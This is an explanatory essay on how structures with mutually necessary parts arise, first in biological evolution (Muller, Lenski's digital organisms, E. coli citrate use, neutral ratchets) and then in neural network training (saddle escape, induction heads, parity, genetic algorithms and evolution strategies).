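Many structures in living cells stop working if they lose any one of their parts, but a population need not have crossed a fitness valley to build them. The biochemist Michael Behe argued against evolution in 1996 by claiming that earlier versions of such structures, with one part missing, would have been useless. He called these systems "irreducibly complex". A more neutral name is interlocking complexity, which means only that the parts have become necessary to one another. The geneticist H. J. Muller had already explained in 1918 how this can happen.

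### Muller's argument

In Muller's account, a new part is often helpful but not necessary at first. Later mutations in other genes only have to work in organisms that already have the part, and some of them come to depend on it. Muller wrote that features which were "originally merely an asset finally became necessary", in a passage quoted by TalkOrigins, a website that answers creationist arguments. He inferred that a large share of mutations should be lethal. In 1939 he used the same reasoning to explain why evolution rarely runs backwards, and added that a new part could become established "with or without the aid of selection".

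For example, suppose protein A can do a job alone, but B and C each help it a little. A then changes to a form, A′, that works better but needs both B and C.

| Stage | Fitness | Without A or A′ | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.00 | 0 | – | – |
| B joins | 1.01 | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| C joins | 1.02 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| A becomes A′ | 1.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fitness rises at every step, yet by the end, losing any of the three parts is fatal. If B and C made no difference at first and A′ were no better than A, fitness would stay at 1.00 throughout, and genetic drift could take the population along the same path.

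A can change only after both helper mutations have occurred, so four of the six possible orders are lethal. This is a case of one-sided sign epistasis.

Biologists usually test whether a part is necessary by removing it. In the example, removing any one of A′, B and C would kill the organism, but the population never passed through any of the three resulting genotypes. Its last step changed an existing part, and undoing that change gives a working organism with a fitness of 1.02. Removal experiments therefore show that the parts need one another now, but they can't show that a population crossed a valley.

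Behe's argument depends on treating every precursor as the present system with a part missing. TalkOrigins gives the counterexample of a crude bridge made of three stones in a row. Someone lays a flat slab across all three, then removes the middle stone. The bridge was usable at every stage, but it now needs the slab and both outer stones. The middle stone was scaffolding, an earlier part that made the later structure reachable and was then removed. An earlier function can also make a later structure reachable and then be lost.

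Muller's argument establishes that interlocking structures can arise without a valley. It doesn't establish how any particular one arose.

### Rewards for simpler functions

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) could recover every ancestor of their digital organisms, which nobody can do for an eye. The organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for processing time. A program earned extra time by performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction available was NAND, and EQU needs at least five NAND operations. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

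Every population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but perform none of the nine functions.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU did not evolve it, even though they produced more genotypes, about 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million when all functions were rewarded. No particular simpler function was essential. Lenski and colleagues withheld the reward for every possible choice of one or two simpler functions, 36 in all, and EQU evolved at least once in each case.

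In the population they examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The program differed by a single mutation from its parent, which could not perform EQU but already had 34 of the 35 instructions. Of the 35, 22 also served simpler functions. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that produced it destroyed at least one simpler function.

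Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the intermediate stages. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. This is a good answer to the claim that interlocking parts cannot evolve gradually, but the experiment doesn't show how often such intermediates occur in nature. The rewards were also very large, since EQU multiplied a program's energy supply by 32. EQU never evolved in the 50 runs without intermediate rewards, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

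### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

One mutation on the path to EQU in that population disabled the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genotype, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU, a case of stochastic tunnelling. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program with EQU, it could no longer perform EQU.

The same test gave the same result in two of the other 22 successful populations. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) tested whether such cases matter for adaptation in general. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, they compared digital populations that could not keep harmful mutations with unrestricted ones. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations let them cross valleys they could not have crossed otherwise. This is a strong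 result because most harmful mutations are only a burden, so one might have expected populations to do better without them.

In a blog post, Covert describes these events as extremely rare but adds that evolution can stall for very long periods without them. The same test is hard to run on living organisms because researchers would have to follow the effects and fates of all mutations, according to the summary published with the data.

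Digital organisms also mutate unusually often. In the 2003 experiment, a given instruction changed into a particular other one about once in 10,000 copies, far more often than a given DNA letter changes in a bacterium. Tunnelling should therefore be much more common in these programs than in bacterial populations of the same size. But bacterial populations can be much larger, so we can't infer from these experiments how often bacteria cross valleys by tunnelling.

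### Mutations that prepare the way

A mutation can make a later innovation possible without being harmful itself. The best-known case comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*. The flasks contain citrate, which these bacteria normally can't use for growth when oxygen is present. After 15 years, cells in one population evolved the ability to use it. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that no other population had done so after 30 years.

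Lenski's group freezes samples every 500 generations so that they can restart evolution from earlier points, as National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old* describes. When Blount, Borland and Lenski did this in 2008, citrate use evolved again only from later ancestors, so something in the population's history had made it more likely. The new ability depended on the genetic background that earlier mutations had left behind. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) stresses that it did not need several mutations to appear at once.

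One of these earlier mutations raised the activity of citrate synthase, an enzyme in the cell's central metabolism. In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) found that the mutation already helped the cells grow on acetate and later helped the first, weak citrate users survive. Once further mutations had improved citrate use, the higher enzyme activity became harmful, and new mutations reduced it. In a commentary, *Evolution retraces its steps to advance*, Kliebenstein (2015) describes the trait as having evolved through two mutations with opposite effects.

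The first mutation thus acted as scaffolding. It spread because it was useful for something else, and later mutations partly reversed its effect after it had helped the new trait evolve. Someone who studied only the final bacteria would have trouble guessing that higher enzyme activity had ever been an advantage.

It is less clear why the other eleven populations haven't evolved the same ability. Leon and colleagues argue that a lineage had to keep its potential to use citrate until competition from other mutants eased, but they write that the full set of events that made the innovation possible is unknown. Because it arose in only one population, we can't tell from it how common this route is. It also involves one mutation enabling another, rather than many parts that all need one another.

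### Neutral ratchets

Muller's remark that a new part needs no help from selection later grew into a theory. Arlin Stoltzfus named it constructive neutral evolution in 1999. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, list five ingredients, which are easiest to follow in the case of a duplicated gene:

1. The duplication gives the cell a spare copy that it doesn't need (excess capacity).
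2. While both copies work, damage to one does no harm, although the same damage would have been harmful before (epistasis).
3. Genetic drift can therefore spread the damage through the population.
4. Mutations that damage a gene are much more common than mutations that give it a new function (biased variation).
5. Once each copy has lost something that the other still provides, selection removes organisms that lose either copy (purifying selection).

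This process crosses no fitness valley, because the remedy is in place before the defect appears. The cell ends up needing two genes to do what one did before. Going back would require a mutation that repairs the particular damage, and each further defect makes this less likely, which is why biologists compare the process to a ratchet.

The best-tested case is a proton pump that acidifies compartments inside cells. In animals and most other eukaryotes, the pump includes a ring made of two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. In fungi, the ring also needs a third, Vma11, which occupies a fixed place next to Vma16. Vma3 and Vma11 come from a gene that duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, which lived about 800 million years ago.

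Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, inferred the sequence of the protein before the duplication from 139 modern sequences. They made its gene and put it into yeast that couldn't grow in high concentrations of calcium because they lacked one or both of the modern proteins, Vma3 and Vma11. The ancestral protein restored growth when either was missing, and partly restored it when both were. Each of the two proteins that descended from it in early fungi could replace only its own modern counterpart.

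The ancestral protein could sit on either side of Vma16. After the duplication, each copy lost the ability to sit on one side, so a ring needed both copies to close. Two historical mutations were nearly enough to reproduce this loss. One stopped the ancestral protein from working as Vma3, and the other greatly reduced its ability to work as Vma11.

Finnigan and colleagues found no evidence that Vma11 had gained a new function. In *A ratchet for protein complexity*, the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle (2012) wrote that nobody can ever rule out some subtle advantage, but that neutrality is the most reasonable default. There is at least one hint of such an advantage, because the mutation that stopped the ancestral protein from working as Vma3 also made it better at Vma11's job, and selection might have favoured that.

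Similar splits may have occurred in other lineages. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* identifies at least eight separate duplications that resemble the one in fungi. This repetition fits the neutral theory, since damaging mutations are common enough to recur. But it would also be expected if specialised copies worked better, so it is stronger evidence that the change evolves easily than that it is neutral.

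Proposed examples of neutral ratchets include some of the largest structures in the cell. In yeast, the ribosome that makes proteins inside mitochondria has 73 subunits and serves seven protein-coding genes. Its counterpart in trypanosomes, a group of single-celled parasites, has 126 subunits and serves twelve. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues consider the extra parts most probably unnecessary. They also acknowledge that most, if not all, of the proposed examples remain speculative and that the theory still has no mathematical form, so it can't yet predict how often such ratchets should add parts, or how much an unnecessary part can reduce fitness before selection removes it.

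### Two kinds of neutral interlocking in the Quandary Den

Walsh (2026), in *Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den*, studied neutral ratchets in a simple computer game. A team of characters fights fixed opponents on a grid, and each gene specifies one character's moves and attacks. The team gains points by wearing down its opponents and loses points when its own members get hurt. Evolution begins with one random gene and continues until that gene achieves the maximum score. After that, each generation has a 1% chance of gaining a gene and a separate 1% chance of losing one. Extra genes can't raise the score, so selection doesn't favour them.

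Walsh ran the game both with and without selection against mutations that lower the score and found two ways for genes to become necessary to one another.

In the first, the necessary attacks spread over more and more characters. Biologists call this subfunctionalisation, and it also happened in the fungal pump. Each character contributes less as the team grows, and the dependence is loose, in that a random new gene could generally replace any existing one.

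The second involves masking, which appeared when characters could hit their teammates, all started from the same square, and gained new genes by duplication. A fight ends as soon as the opponents are beaten, so attacks planned for later never happen, and selection can't remove them even if they would hit teammates. Adding a character may end the fight sooner, which masks more of these attacks. If the team then loses a character, the fight lasts longer, the masked attacks land, and the score can fall below zero. Losing one character can therefore lower the score by more than the maximum that a single character originally achieved alone.

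Gene numbers might also grow without a ratchet, because there are more working teams with many genes than with few. To check this, Walsh generated 65,536 random teams of each size and counted those that worked. Under the conditions that produced masking, evolved teams tended to have more genes than these counts predicted, which suggests a ratchet. When characters could attack only adjacent squares, working teams were so rare that Walsh had to compare teams that scored at least half the maximum.

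The ratchet was not the usual outcome. In most conditions, selection against lower scores led to fewer genes than no selection at all. The initial experiments also used a population of one, which left out competition between variants, and some runs got stuck and had to start again. Walsh warns against reading too much into the model but sees a resemblance between masking and RNA editing in trypanosomes. These cells must correct many of their genetic messages before making working proteins from them. On the neutral account, the editing machinery came first and allowed the errors to accumulate.

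### Hidden variation

The routes so far add or change one part at a time. *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation* (Trotter et al., 2013) uses a simple model to consider how a sexual population might gain several parts together, even if each would be harmful without the others. In the model, some mutations have no effect until something reveals them. Stress could reveal them, for example by overloading the proteins that help other proteins fold.

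While the mutations are hidden, selection can't remove them, so drift can make some of them common. Suppose a useful combination needs three mutations. If each is present in one organism in 1,000 and they occur independently, only one organism in a billion has all three. If each is present in 20% of organisms, one in 125 has all three.

Recombination also breaks up the combination less often when the three mutations are common. If a species has one copy of each gene and the mutations are unlinked, a carrier of all three that mates with an organism that has none passes the full set to 12.5% of their offspring on average. If each mutation is present in 20% of possible mates, the average rises to about 22%.

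The other half of the argument is the number of possible combinations. A hundred hidden mutations form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. Wider valleys are harder to cross, but there are many more of them. Trotter and colleagues conclude that hidden variation could make complex adaptations common. They even claim that this "effectively dismantles" irreducible complexity as an argument against evolution.

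That last claim is right about what is possible, but we can't tell from the model how common such adaptations are in nature. That depends on how many combinations are beneficial and how often something reveals them. There are 33 times as many triples as pairs, but this helps little if a triple is 1,000 times less likely to be useful.

### Which routes have living things taken?

Of these routes, the neutral ratchet has the best evidence that it built a structure with necessary parts in nature, because researchers have rebuilt and tested the ancestors of the fungal pump. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues call this kind of reconstruction the "gold standard". It can also show where selection acted. In the evolution of vertebrate haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, the first pairing of two subunits may have been neutral and spread by drift. Selection could then have favoured the next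 step, which joined four subunits and immediately brought a benefit because they could bind oxygen cooperatively.

Evolution probably produced many complex organs by building on simpler functions, and Lenski and colleagues cite comparative and experimental evidence for this. But researchers have traced such a structure through every ancestor only in digital organisms. The citrate experiment adds direct evidence from living bacteria that one useful mutation can help lead to another.

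The evidence that such structures evolve through harmful intermediate steps is weaker. Swaps of paired bases in RNA show that natural populations cross fitness valleys, but these swaps mostly preserve an existing structure rather than build a new one. The clearest evidence that harmful steps help build interlocking structures still comes from digital organisms. The case that hidden variation helps populations cross wide valleys rests on a model. Both routes remain possible, but finding that every part of a structure is necessary is no reason to assume either one without evidence about the structure's ancestors.

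## How gradient descent builds circuits with several necessary parts

Neural networks also develop structures whose parts depend on one another. Some may arise as Muller described, when a part that was at first only helpful becomes necessary. But gradient descent can also strengthen all the parts together, starting when each is very weak, even if none is useful alone.

### A circuit with k parts

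A simple model of such a circuit has k weights and the loss

½(1 − w₁w₂…w_k)²

The output is the product of the weights, and the correct output is 1. If any weight is zero, the output is zero, so every part is necessary. With k = 2, this is the two-weight saddle described earlier.

The downward slope for each weight is the product of all the others, multiplied by the remaining error. If every weight starts at the same small value ε, they stay equal, and each grows at first at a rate of about w^(k − 1). In units of 1/η, where η is the learning rate, the time to escape is then about

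- ln(1/ε) for two parts
- 1/((k − 2)ε^(k − 2)) for three or more

With all weights starting at 0.01, this gives:

| Parts | Initial slope for each weight | Escape time | Steps at a learning rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 0.00000001 | 330,000 | 3.3 million |

Every part receives a small gradient from the first step, and the loss never rises, so there is no barrier to cross. Training is instead slowed by a plateau that gets longer with each added part. With four parts, each weight has grown only from 0.01 to 0.1 after 99% of the plateau, and the loss has fallen by just 0.0001 from its initial 0.5. Starting all four weights at 0.1 would shorten the plateau from 5,000 to 50 units of training time.

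If only one weight starts at exactly zero, its slope is the product of the others, so it changes first and the others change after it. No weight ever changes if two start at exactly zero, because every slope then has a factor of zero. A population that lacks two all-or-nothing parts is in much the same position. Networks avoid the problem by starting with random weights, which amount to a weak version of every part.

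The plateau can turn into a barrier if the loss includes a penalty on the weights. Adding 0.05(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) to the three-part loss makes weights that start at 0.01 shrink to zero, although a solution with a loss of about 0.14 exists. The weights grow only if they start above about 0.1, because the penalty rises with the square of the weights and the benefit only with their cube. With two parts, both rise with the square, which is why the origin remained a saddle in the earlier example with a penalty.

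Rawal and DeWeese (2026, *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*) found the same dependence on the number of parts in deep networks with smooth nonlinear neurons, where the parts are whole layers instead of single weights. If r layers start at a small scale ε, the time to escape the saddle grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2 and as 1/ε^(r − 2) for larger r. Layers that start at an ordinary scale don't affect the exponent. The escape time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between the inputs and the correct outputs. These predictions closely matched escape times on two standard image datasets. They don't apply when the correlation is zero, as it is for some tasks.

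### From one saddle to the next

A network that leaves one plateau may soon reach another. Take two separate pairs of weights with the loss

½(4 − ab)² + ½(1 − cd)²

If all four weights start at 0.01, a and b at first grow at four times the rate of c and d. After about 1.8 units of time, ab is close to 4, while c and d are still about 0.06. By then the loss has dropped from 8.5 to about 0.5, and it stays there until c and d have grown, at around time 4.6. Between these two times, the network is close to a second saddle, where a and b are 2 and c and d are zero.

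This is saddle-to-saddle learning, in which long plateaus in the loss alternate with sudden drops, and the network computes something more complex after each drop. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), mathematicians have proved that it happens in linear networks and in two-layer nonlinear networks trained on particular data. Whether it happens throughout training in deeper networks is an open question. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) covers only the first escape from a saddle and finds a bias towards weight matrices of rank one, which pass on a single pattern.

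Rawal and DeWeese showed that when a network outputs a single number, it can learn several features of the task together as it leaves the first saddle, rather than after a separate plateau for each.

The stages also depend on the optimiser. Spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the Muon optimiser, moves a weight matrix at the same speed in every direction. With it, c and d in the example would reach 1 before a and b reached 2, without stopping at any saddle. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) warns that this speed has a drawback, because learning simple components first often acts as a curriculum for the harder ones.

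### Induction heads

The best-studied circuit with several parts lets a language model continue a repeated pattern. If a text mentions a character called Vorn Tassel and "Vorn" comes up again later, the model can use the earlier mention to predict "Tassel", even though the name never appeared in its training data.

A transformer does this with attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones. A previous-token head first copies information about "Vorn" into the position of "Tassel". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Vorn" uses this information to locate that position and copies "Tassel" to the output. The induction head can't do this without the information the first head copies, and that copying seems useless for this purpose without the induction head.

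Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed abruptly in models with at least two layers, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and caused a visible bump in the loss curve, but they never formed in one-layer models. The researchers then changed the architecture so that a head could match a token by what came before it without a separate previous-token step. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier context in this way and deeper models learned it sooner, as expected if the delay came from having to build two parts.

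In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) gave a small transformer two labelled images and a third to label. The third belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to read them from the context. It first learned to choose between the two labels at random. Its accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, then rose quickly to almost 100%. To study the circuit's steps separately, the researchers repeated the training with some of them fixed in their finished form from the start.

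| Steps supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Suddenly, over about 200,000 training steps |
| Attending to the previous token | Much as before |
| Attending to the previous token and copying its information | Suddenly, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | After a short plateau, over about 50,000 steps |
| Everything except matching | Almost smoothly |
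| Everything except copying the label | Smoothly |

The sudden drop thus seems to come from three parts that each form smoothly when the other two are in place: the previous-token step, the matching and the copying. A product of three factors behaves the same way. The parts also respond to different features of the data, since more image classes slowed the learning of the matching step and more labels slowed the learning of the copying step.

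The circuit needs all three steps but no particular head. When Singh and colleagues removed the strongest induction head from the trained network, accuracy fell by only about 1% because the other heads compensated. A network with just one head in its second layer could also learn the task but took longer, so spare heads speed up learning even though the finished circuit can work without them.

### Starting from exactly zero

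In the product model, two weights at exactly zero stop training for good. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, showed that an induction head can form even when every weight starts at zero. Their simplified transformer sees N items, each followed by its label, and then has to label one of the items again. They proved that 19 numbers describe the network throughout training, and found that only three of them matter in the end. These three develop in a fixed order:

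1. The output. An attention head with zero weights is not switched off, because it averages everything it can see. The correct label is part of that average, so the output layer gets a slope proportional to 1/N.
2. The matching. The first layer also averages, which leaves a trace of each item at the position of its label. Once the output works, this trace gives the matching step a slope proportional to 1/N².
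3. The previous-token step. With the other two in place, attending to the preceding item brings a large benefit, and this part develops quickly.

The whole process takes time proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs makes it take about four times as long. The proof of this timing assumes that only the three important numbers can change, but training looked much the same when all 19 could.

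Unlike a missing gene, an untrained attention head already does a little of its job by accident, which is enough for the next part to build on. Whether a network can build a circuit therefore depends on what the circuit's parts do before training, as well as on how many parts it needs.

Ordinary text gives a different result for context length. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before induction heads form is roughly proportional to

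1 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the batch size and C the context length in tokens. Doubling the context thus reduces the number of steps by about 35%, although the model reads about 30% more tokens in total. The two results are compatible, because a longer context in the simplified task only adds wrong answers, while in real text it also adds repetitions to learn from. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads never formed. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference to the timing.

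The heads can appear suddenly without any change in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to the heads and found them spread evenly throughout training. The heads kept developing even with 95% of the examples masked during the period when the heads normally emerge. These results fit a slow build-up on a plateau much better than a sudden change caused by a lucky batch.

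### Parity and hidden progress

In some tasks, getting most of the parts right doesn't improve performance. In a sparse parity task, the network receives n bits and must determine whether the number of ones at k hidden positions is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the k bits can still only guess. With 50 bits and three hidden positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and only the correct set gives better-than-chance predictions.

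Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that various networks can learn to compute the parity of k bits out of n, with a long flat stretch followed by a sudden drop in loss. The number of training steps was about n to a power proportional to k, close to the theoretical minimum for a broad class of learning methods. Their analysis shows that gradient descent steadily strengthens the weights on the right bits rather than finding them by random search, but neither the loss nor the error rate reflects this progress until late in training.

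The signal exists because neurons are nonlinear. If each bit is coded as 1 or −1, the answer is the product of the relevant bits. Suppose a ReLU neuron weights 51 inputs equally and two of them are relevant. The average slope for each relevant input is then 49 times as steep as for any other input, although no single input predicts the answer. With four relevant inputs, the slope for each is only 1/49 as steep as it was with two. Adding more relevant bits weakens the signal further, and it soon becomes too small to distinguish from the noise of random batches.

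### Staircases

Simpler terms can make the same product much easier to learn. With inputs of 1 or −1, compare these three functions:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₄ + x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The third is a staircase. Its first term lets the network reduce the loss by using x₁ alone. Once some neurons respond to x₁, the second term makes x₂ useful to them, and the third term does the same for x₃. The network has to learn to use only one new input at each stage.

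In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define a function's leap as the largest number of new inputs needed at any one stage. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 3 for the other two functions. They conjecture that with d inputs, training time grows roughly as d^leap, or as d² if the leap is 1. With 1,000 inputs, the staircase would take on the order of a million steps and the plain product a billion. They prove a version of this conjecture for certain functions and two-layer networks, under technical assumptions about training, and show that the network learns the inputs in sequence, moving from saddle to saddle.

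The digital organisms of Lenski and colleagues likewise evolved the EQU function only when simpler functions were also rewarded. But an easier task helps only if the harder one can reuse what was learned from it. The second function in the list has a simple term, x₄, which is not in the product, so learning it does not make x₁, x₂ and x₃ easier to learn.

### Do networks use scaffolding?

The early terms of a staircase remain part of the answer. Scaffolding may later disappear, and the evidence that networks use it is mixed.

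Some attention heads change their role during training. Function-vector heads carry information about which task the examples in a prompt illustrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that many of them behave like induction heads early in training and gradually lose that behaviour, and that no head changed in the opposite direction. The early induction behaviour looks like scaffolding for the later role, but observing the change doesn't show whether a head needed the first role to acquire the second.

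A more direct test is to discourage the supposed scaffold, induction heads, from forming. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) excluded from the loss every token that an induction circuit could predict. Its models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, without the usual abrupt change. They could still learn from examples in the prompt to give answers that did not appear there. This ability therefore does not require strong induction heads to form first, though the weak ones that remained may have helped.

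The best evidence that one circuit can help another comes from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). Its experiments used a similar image-labelling task, but each class kept the same label throughout training. The network first read the label from the matching example in the context. Much later, it switched to recalling the image's label from training and finding that label in the context. The second layer hardly changed during the switch, but heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and attended to the current token instead.

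The shared second layer affected how quickly networks learned the first strategy, and whether they learned it at all. When only the first strategy could solve the task, networks got stuck on a long plateau, but they learned quickly if the researchers gave them a second layer from a network that had ended up with the other strategy. A second layer taken from the middle of training on only the remembering strategy also worked. If the remembering strategy had already formed completely, the first strategy never appeared.

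The lasting strategy's half-finished parts helped to build a temporary strategy, which formed faster and dominated for a while before fading. This is the reverse of ordinary scaffolding, in which a temporary structure helps to build a permanent one.

A circuit can also be replaced while the model's behaviour stays nearly the same. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed how language models learn to match verbs to their subjects, as in "the letters from my uncle were". A billion-parameter model had learned this after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Two attention heads carried the information at that point, but a different head had taken over by the end of training. The circuit had also shrunk, and 18 neurons and one head could carry most of the signal. Nobody has tested whether the later head needed the earlier ones. Still,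 as with the citrate-using bacteria, someone who examined only the finished model would get the wrong idea of how it first learned to match verbs to subjects.

### What gradients can and cannot reach

Gradient descent has its greatest advantage over mutation and selection when parts can exist in a weak form and strengthening them all a little improves performance a little. It can then build a circuit that needs two or three such parts without much difficulty. A population that needs two all-or-nothing parts can't build them up gradually. It does better when each part is useful on its own or when genes have graded effects, but even then each mutation has to arise and spread.

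Gradient descent's advantage over evolution shrinks as the signal weakens. Neither process can find a circuit that computes parity over dozens of bits, because a circuit that reads all but one of the relevant bits performs no better than one that reads none. Even if the surface has no barriers, a search can fail because the route takes too long, as on Kaznatcheev's single-peaked fitness landscapes. Rawal and DeWeese point out that training stops when the computing budget runs out, so the model lacks anything that has not emerged by then.

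The training signal for a circuit can also disappear because the network has learned an easier solution. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. The networks relied only on the simple one. Their performance stayed perfect when all the complex features were scrambled, but fell to chance when the simple one was. Once the simple feature had brought the loss close to zero, little gradient remained to build a circuit for the others. Natural selection likewise doesn't favour a second way of doing a job that an organism already does well enough, unless the second way brings some further benefit.

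## Whether the search method or the surface makes the difference

Fitness valleys can trap populations, while large neural networks mostly train without getting trapped. One explanation is that mutation and selection search less effectively than gradient descent. Another is that fitness landscapes have barriers that the loss landscapes of large networks lack. Running mutation and selection on a neural network's loss surface can distinguish between these explanations.

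In the two-weight network with a small penalty on each weight, a search that switches one weight at a time between 0 and 1 gets stuck at (0, 0). If each mutation instead adds a small random number to each weight, about 47% of mutations lower the loss, so a search that keeps improvements soon leaves the origin without computing a gradient. The restriction on mutations, rather than selection itself, trapped the first search.

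### Selection follows the slope on average

Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, extends this to any smooth surface. A parent with n parameters produces M offspring by adding an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every parameter. The offspring with the lowest loss replaces the parent, unless the parent is better than all of them. For small mutations, the argument has four steps:

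1. Split each mutation into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The part along the gradient has length σu, where u is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, however many parameters there are.
2. The mutation changes the loss by about σ|∇f|u, where |∇f| is the steepness of the slope. The sideways part has almost no effect.
3. The winner is therefore the offspring with the most negative u. If every u is positive, which happens with probability 1/2ᴹ, the parent stays.
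4. The sideways parts don't affect which offspring wins, so they average out to zero.

The average step is then

−c_M σ ∇f / |∇f|

where c_M is the winner's average downhill distance in units of σ, counting zero when the parent stays. This is normalised gradient descent, in which the step has the same length however steep the slope is. Each individual run also wanders sideways at random.

The value of c_M is about 0.4 for one offspring and 2.0 for 30, and approaches √(2 ln M) for very large M. With 30 offspring, the parent therefore moves about five times as far per generation as with one, but this requires 30 times as many loss measurements.

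### What the wandering costs

On a curved surface, the sideways movement matters. A random mutation raises the loss by an average of ½σ² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, in addition to the effect of the slope. With one offspring per generation, the parent accepts about half of all mutations, so the average change in loss per generation is

−σ|∇f| / √(2π) + ¼σ² Σλ

If mutations are too small, progress is slow, and if they are too large, the second term cancels it. At the best size, the loss falls by |∇f|² / (2π Σλ) per generation. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, lowers the loss by about |∇f|² / λ_max per step. Dividing one by the other gives

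slowdown ≈ 2π × Σλ / λ_max

The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. What matters is how many directions have curvatures comparable to the largest. Studies cited by Whitelam found that the k-th largest curvature of many networks is roughly proportional to k⁻ᵃ, with a between about 0.8 and 1.3. The formula then gives these slowdowns:

| Curvatures | 1 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
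|---|---|---|
| All equal | 6.3 million | 6.3 billion |
| a = 0.8 | 470 | 1,950 |
| a = 1 | 90 | 134 |
| a = 1.3 | 24 | 25 |

The first row is consistent with the traditional view that random search is hopeless in many dimensions. The other rows suggest that selection is slower than gradient descent on a network's surface but still usable. In Whitelam's simulations on quadratic surfaces, the slowdown followed this pattern over a 100,000-fold range of parameter counts.

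The argument about the average step fails when the slope is not much larger than σ times the largest curvature. This happens at saddles and minima, and it happens sooner when mutations are larger. In a test on a network with 241 parameters, the average loss followed normalised gradient descent until the slope became this shallow.

The slowdown formula needs the stronger assumption that the Hessian is fixed and has only positive eigenvalues. Real loss surfaces are not quadratic, and Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout language model training. Whitelam therefore calls the formula a plausible scaling argument and not a proof. The formula also doesn't give how long selection takes to leave a saddle or cross a plateau, which can take up much of training.

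### Evolution strategies on language models

Researchers have tested a related method on much larger networks. Evolution strategies make N randomly altered copies of a model, measure each copy's reward on a task and then update the original:

θ(new) = θ(old) + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the random change made to copy i, and Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which that copy's reward exceeds the average. The constant α sets the step size. The model moves towards the copies that did better than average and away from those that did worse.

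In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies per step. The task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Evolution strategies beat two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on every model. They raised accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the better of PPO and GRPO reached 55.1%. On the smallest model they raised it from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither PPO nor GRPO got past 0.5%.

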